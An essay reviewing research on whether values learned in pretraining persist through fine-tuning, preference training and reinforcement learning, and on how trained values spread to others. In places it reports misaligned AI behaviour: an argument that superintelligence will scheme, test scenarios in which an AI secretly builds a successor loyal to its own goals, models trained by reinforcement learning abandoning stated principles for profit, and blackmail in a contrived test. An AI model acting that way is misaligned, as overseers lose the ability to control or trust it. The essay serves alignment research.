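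Another commenter pointed out that a planner maximises its own internal evaluation of the future, and that this evaluation could be based on a learned concept such as loyalty or keeping promises. Consequentialism would then be compatible with decent behaviour, as long as the concept held up under a determined search for loopholes. Pretraining plausibly supplies such concepts, as the evidence from moral judgements suggests, but it doesn't determine which of them a later planner will pursue.

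In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that careful thought about superintelligence gives strong reasons to expect it to scheme unless there is a technical breakthrough, but he objects to the way Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue for a similar conclusion.

In the comments on his earlier post, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model with reinforcement learning and no pretraining, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed benign after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any human language. He said that spending a large share of computing power on reinforcement learning wouldn't matter much by itself, because what matters is whether it has diluted the effects of pretraining until they are irrelevant.

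## Whether values from pretraining last through later training

Byrnes's prediction depends on how much of what a language model learns by imitation survives post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more cloning. Developers then often fit a reward model to people's comparisons between pairs of answers and use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. The reward model learns from people's judgements instead of their writing, but developers build it from a language model, so imitation can affect the reward as well.

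### What a reward model inherits

Llama reward models lean towards agency and Gemma ones towards communion, which is an effect of this kind. Christian and colleagues measured it in ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 27 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing. Each model scored possible answers from a list of words that psychologists had compiled, including agency words such as "success" and communion words such as "friends".

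When the models were asked for the worst thing, the two families' preferences reversed, so the models weren't simply favouring certain words whatever the question. The difference between the families had a moderate effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that favoured a type of word would be better than one from the other family about 61% of the time. Both families valued communion. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 and 2.3 respectively.

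Besides tracing the difference to the pretrained models' word probabilities, Christian and colleagues compared the two families' assistants across their whole shared vocabulary. They scored each token by the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the average probability because the plain ratio gives huge scores to junk that neither model would ever write:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

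where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 10% and 30% scores 0.22. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log-ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically zero. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

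Christian and colleagues tested whether human comparisons remove the difference by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data reduced the difference, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

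Two results suggest that training on 100,000 comparisons isn't always enough to remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and may also preserve its biases.

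People's comparisons rarely bear on questions such as whether freedom is better than love, so many reward functions fit them about equally well. The network's starting point partly determines which one training finds, so it acts as a normative assumption, although nobody chose it for that purpose. A reward function learned from people's judgements therefore also reflects some of what the network learned by imitation.

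Reinforcement learning can then count an inherited preference twice. In its standard form, with a penalty for straying from the original model, it aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets the strength of the reward. Suppose the original model gives "Freedom" odds of 2 to 1 over "Love", and the reward model has inherited a preference strong enough to double those odds. The trained model's odds are then 4 to 1.

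One-word answers to abstract questions are very different from the advice an assistant gives, and these scores don't measure how much a preference for "Freedom" would change that advice. Christian and colleagues do cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. Their training runs also started from models already trained as assistants, so the reward models may have inherited some effects of Meta's and Google's post-training as well as pretraining.

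### Text about how AI systems behave

Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways to show which part of their pretraining matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

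Tice and colleagues measured the effect with 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, half with the options reversed, and counted how often a model chose the misaligned action.

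After pretraining, all four models went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 preference pairs. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles.

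| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, told it is also helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The base models' prompts also said that the model was an AI, so the middle column of results is the closest comparison. In that column, post-training reduced the gap between the first and last models from 36 points to 29, so about four-fifths of the effect remained. With no description of the assistant, the rates were 35% and 13%.

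The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, with thousands of documents for each one. Tice and colleagues therefore wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which they drew from textbooks. The documents about good behaviour still reduced the base model's misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%. The documents about bad behaviour had no effect on them, so their influence was mostly limited to the scenarios they covered.

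Post-training was a weak test of whether the effect could last, because it barely changed the model trained on ordinary text. Its safety examples mainly taught models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests and included little about deception or power-seeking by an AI. The experiment shows that expectations from pretraining can persist through post-training that doesn't address them. OLMo 3 7B, a different model of similar size, made the misaligned choice 14% of the time without these synthetic documents, so there are other ways to reach a low rate.

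After post-training, the model trained on the documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning early what bad behaviour looks like may make it easier for post-training to suppress. But when such documents appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the model chose badly 74% of the time before post-training and 48% afterwards, worse than the ordinary model. Nobody has clearly explained why the timing matters so much.

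The lasting effects were also fairly specific. Stories with kindly AI characters, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, did much less than documents about particular dilemmas. Differences on tests of personality traits such as narcissism mostly disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Their results are good evidence that a model learns what to expect of an "AI assistant" from text, but weaker evidence that it has acquired a general character.

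### Which stage of post-training changes expressed values

*Value Drifts* appears to conflict with both studies, because it attributes an assistant's values largely to supervised fine-tuning. The study followed four Llama and Qwen base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. Its labels matched the researchers' in 92% of a sample of 100.

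Fine-tuning moved the models towards stances that were common in the examples. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points in the smallest Llama model, and most of the rise came in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and training on it made the same model 15 points more supportive but hardly more neutral. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but a model that learns by copying the examples also copies their political stances.

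Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed stances much less. *Value Drifts* calls the changes minimal, which is too strong for at least one topic, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. Still, the general explanation is convincing. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style, so training on them did little to favour one stance over another.

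Preference training could have a large effect when the researchers built pairs of answers that differed in stance. DPO increased the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they were opposed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, left stances almost unchanged in both cases. PPO penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

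*Value Drifts* conflicts with the other two studies less than it seems to. It compares the stages of post-training and leaves pretraining for later work. Its fine-tuning data contained many answers on the topics it tested, while the post-training data in *Alignment Pretraining* contained few examples of the behaviour it tested. The preference data for reward models similarly contain little about freedom and love. All three results fit the explanation that later training replaces what a model learned earlier if the new examples are relevant to it, and otherwise leaves it mostly in place.

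### Documents and conversations about animals

An experiment on animal welfare complicates this account. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose the subject partly because ordinary post-training does little to address it. If training didn't affect values unrelated to it, a concern for animals should survive post-training.

One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associated concern for animals with good results and with helpful AI. Another was trained on a similar number of questions paired with compassionate answers. Both versions then answered 26 questions, 30 times each, about subjects such as farming and wildlife. A language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they mentioned animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives.

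| Further training on unrelated instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents about compassion was far more effective at first than training on conversations, but further training on 5,000 unrelated examples erased the advantage. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the document version learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the conversation version from only 0.19 million. The gap arose because training on conversations usually counts only the assistant's answers. The experiment therefore can't show that documents are better than conversations for teaching values.

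The score also measures more than concern for animals. The version trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from instructions that had nothing to do with animals. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, while one trained on documents about animals scored 55.7%. Knowing how to answer such questions evidently accounts for a good part of the score.

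Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognise that their result conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*. They suggest the order of training may be responsible, since they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them to a base model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced the score when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model.

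The amount of text is another possible explanation. Even when Tice and colleagues added documents only late in training, they used about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used in the animal study. They also adjusted all of the model's parameters, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small set of added parameters, which may be easier to override. The tests differ too. If a model kept choosing the better of two actions but stopped mentioning animals in its written answers, only the animal study's test would detect a loss. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

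Both studies found that it helps to describe the value as something AI assistants have. In the animal study, documents claiming that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals worked better than similar documents that never mentioned AI. We would expect this from a model that clones many authors, because the documents describe the author it will later have to imitate.

### How a trained value spreads to others

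The animal documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them also showed more compassion towards people, even after further fine-tuning. Training on one value often changes others, sometimes for the worse. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

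Liu and colleagues tried to predict such effects from the model before training. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. For 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four base models, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with DPO. Each copy then chose between actions in scenarios where two of the 66 values conflicted. If *a* is how far the model followed a value before training and *a′* is how far it followed it afterwards, the effect is

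(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose

(a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The best methods for predicting these effects used the model's internal activity. One represented each value as a direction, calculated by taking the network's average activity for responses that supported the value and subtracting the average for responses that opposed it. Two values counted as similar if their directions were nearly the same. Methods of this kind achieved a rank correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual effects. Comparing the values' written descriptions, on the assumption that training on one value mostly affects others with similar meanings, achieved a correlation of only 0.05.

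No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty could make a model kinder even if training on kindness didn't make it more honest. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so most of how a trained value spreads remains unpredicted.

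These measurements nevertheless suggest another way that the effects of pretraining can last. Before anyone trains a model on particular values, it already associates some kinds of conduct with each other, and later training partly follows those associations. The associations were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their similarity scores. The models came from two families and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the similarity may reflect the human writing they were all trained on. A developer can therefore replace a value that a model learned from text and still depend on the associations between values that it learned there.

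### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in this evidence. Leading developers now use a great deal of it, but Tice and colleagues left it out, and the preference training they did use stayed close to imitation. In the animal study, reinforcement learning for general helpfulness preserved the compassion scores that supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced. But the experiment was small, and a reward for general helpfulness has little to do with animals.

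*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found the opposite when later training involved the choice in question. Models first trained on text about a charter of principles, then on examples that left it ambiguous whether to follow the charter or seek profit. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the charter text followed the charter more often than a control model, with a difference of 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models reliably learned to prefer profit.

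Models that did write out their reasoning often still used the charter's ideas to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases they had seen only in the earlier text, but then chose profit. Reinforcement learning had left their knowledge of the principles intact but changed whether they acted on them. Checking whether a trained model can state or apply a value is therefore a poor test of whether the value still guides its choices.

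Values can also leave traces after they stop affecting behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model that loses its safety training through later fine-tuning relearns it substantially faster than it first learned it. This helps a developer who notices the loss and retrains the model, but not people who use the model in the meantime. Christian and colleagues cite a study by Murthy and colleagues that followed models through reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

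Evidence from a leading commercial model suggests that values from pretraining last through later training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team gave a pretrained-only version of Gemini supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages. The team was surprised to find that pretraining and fine-tuning together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warned that this may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

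The Gemini experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. The same Google DeepMind team reported in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, that removing the fine-tuning examples that show a bad trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove the trait. The traits they examined included expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. A trait that survives filtering may come from pretraining, or from remaining fine-tuning examples that transmit it without visibly showing it.

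These results are evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning quickly erases what a model learned by imitation. They don't test Byrnes's prediction, which concerns far more extensive reinforcement learning. An experiment to test it would have to start with models that differ only in their pretraining text, increase the amount of reinforcement learning step by step, and measure what the models do in long tasks where acting on a value reduces their reward.
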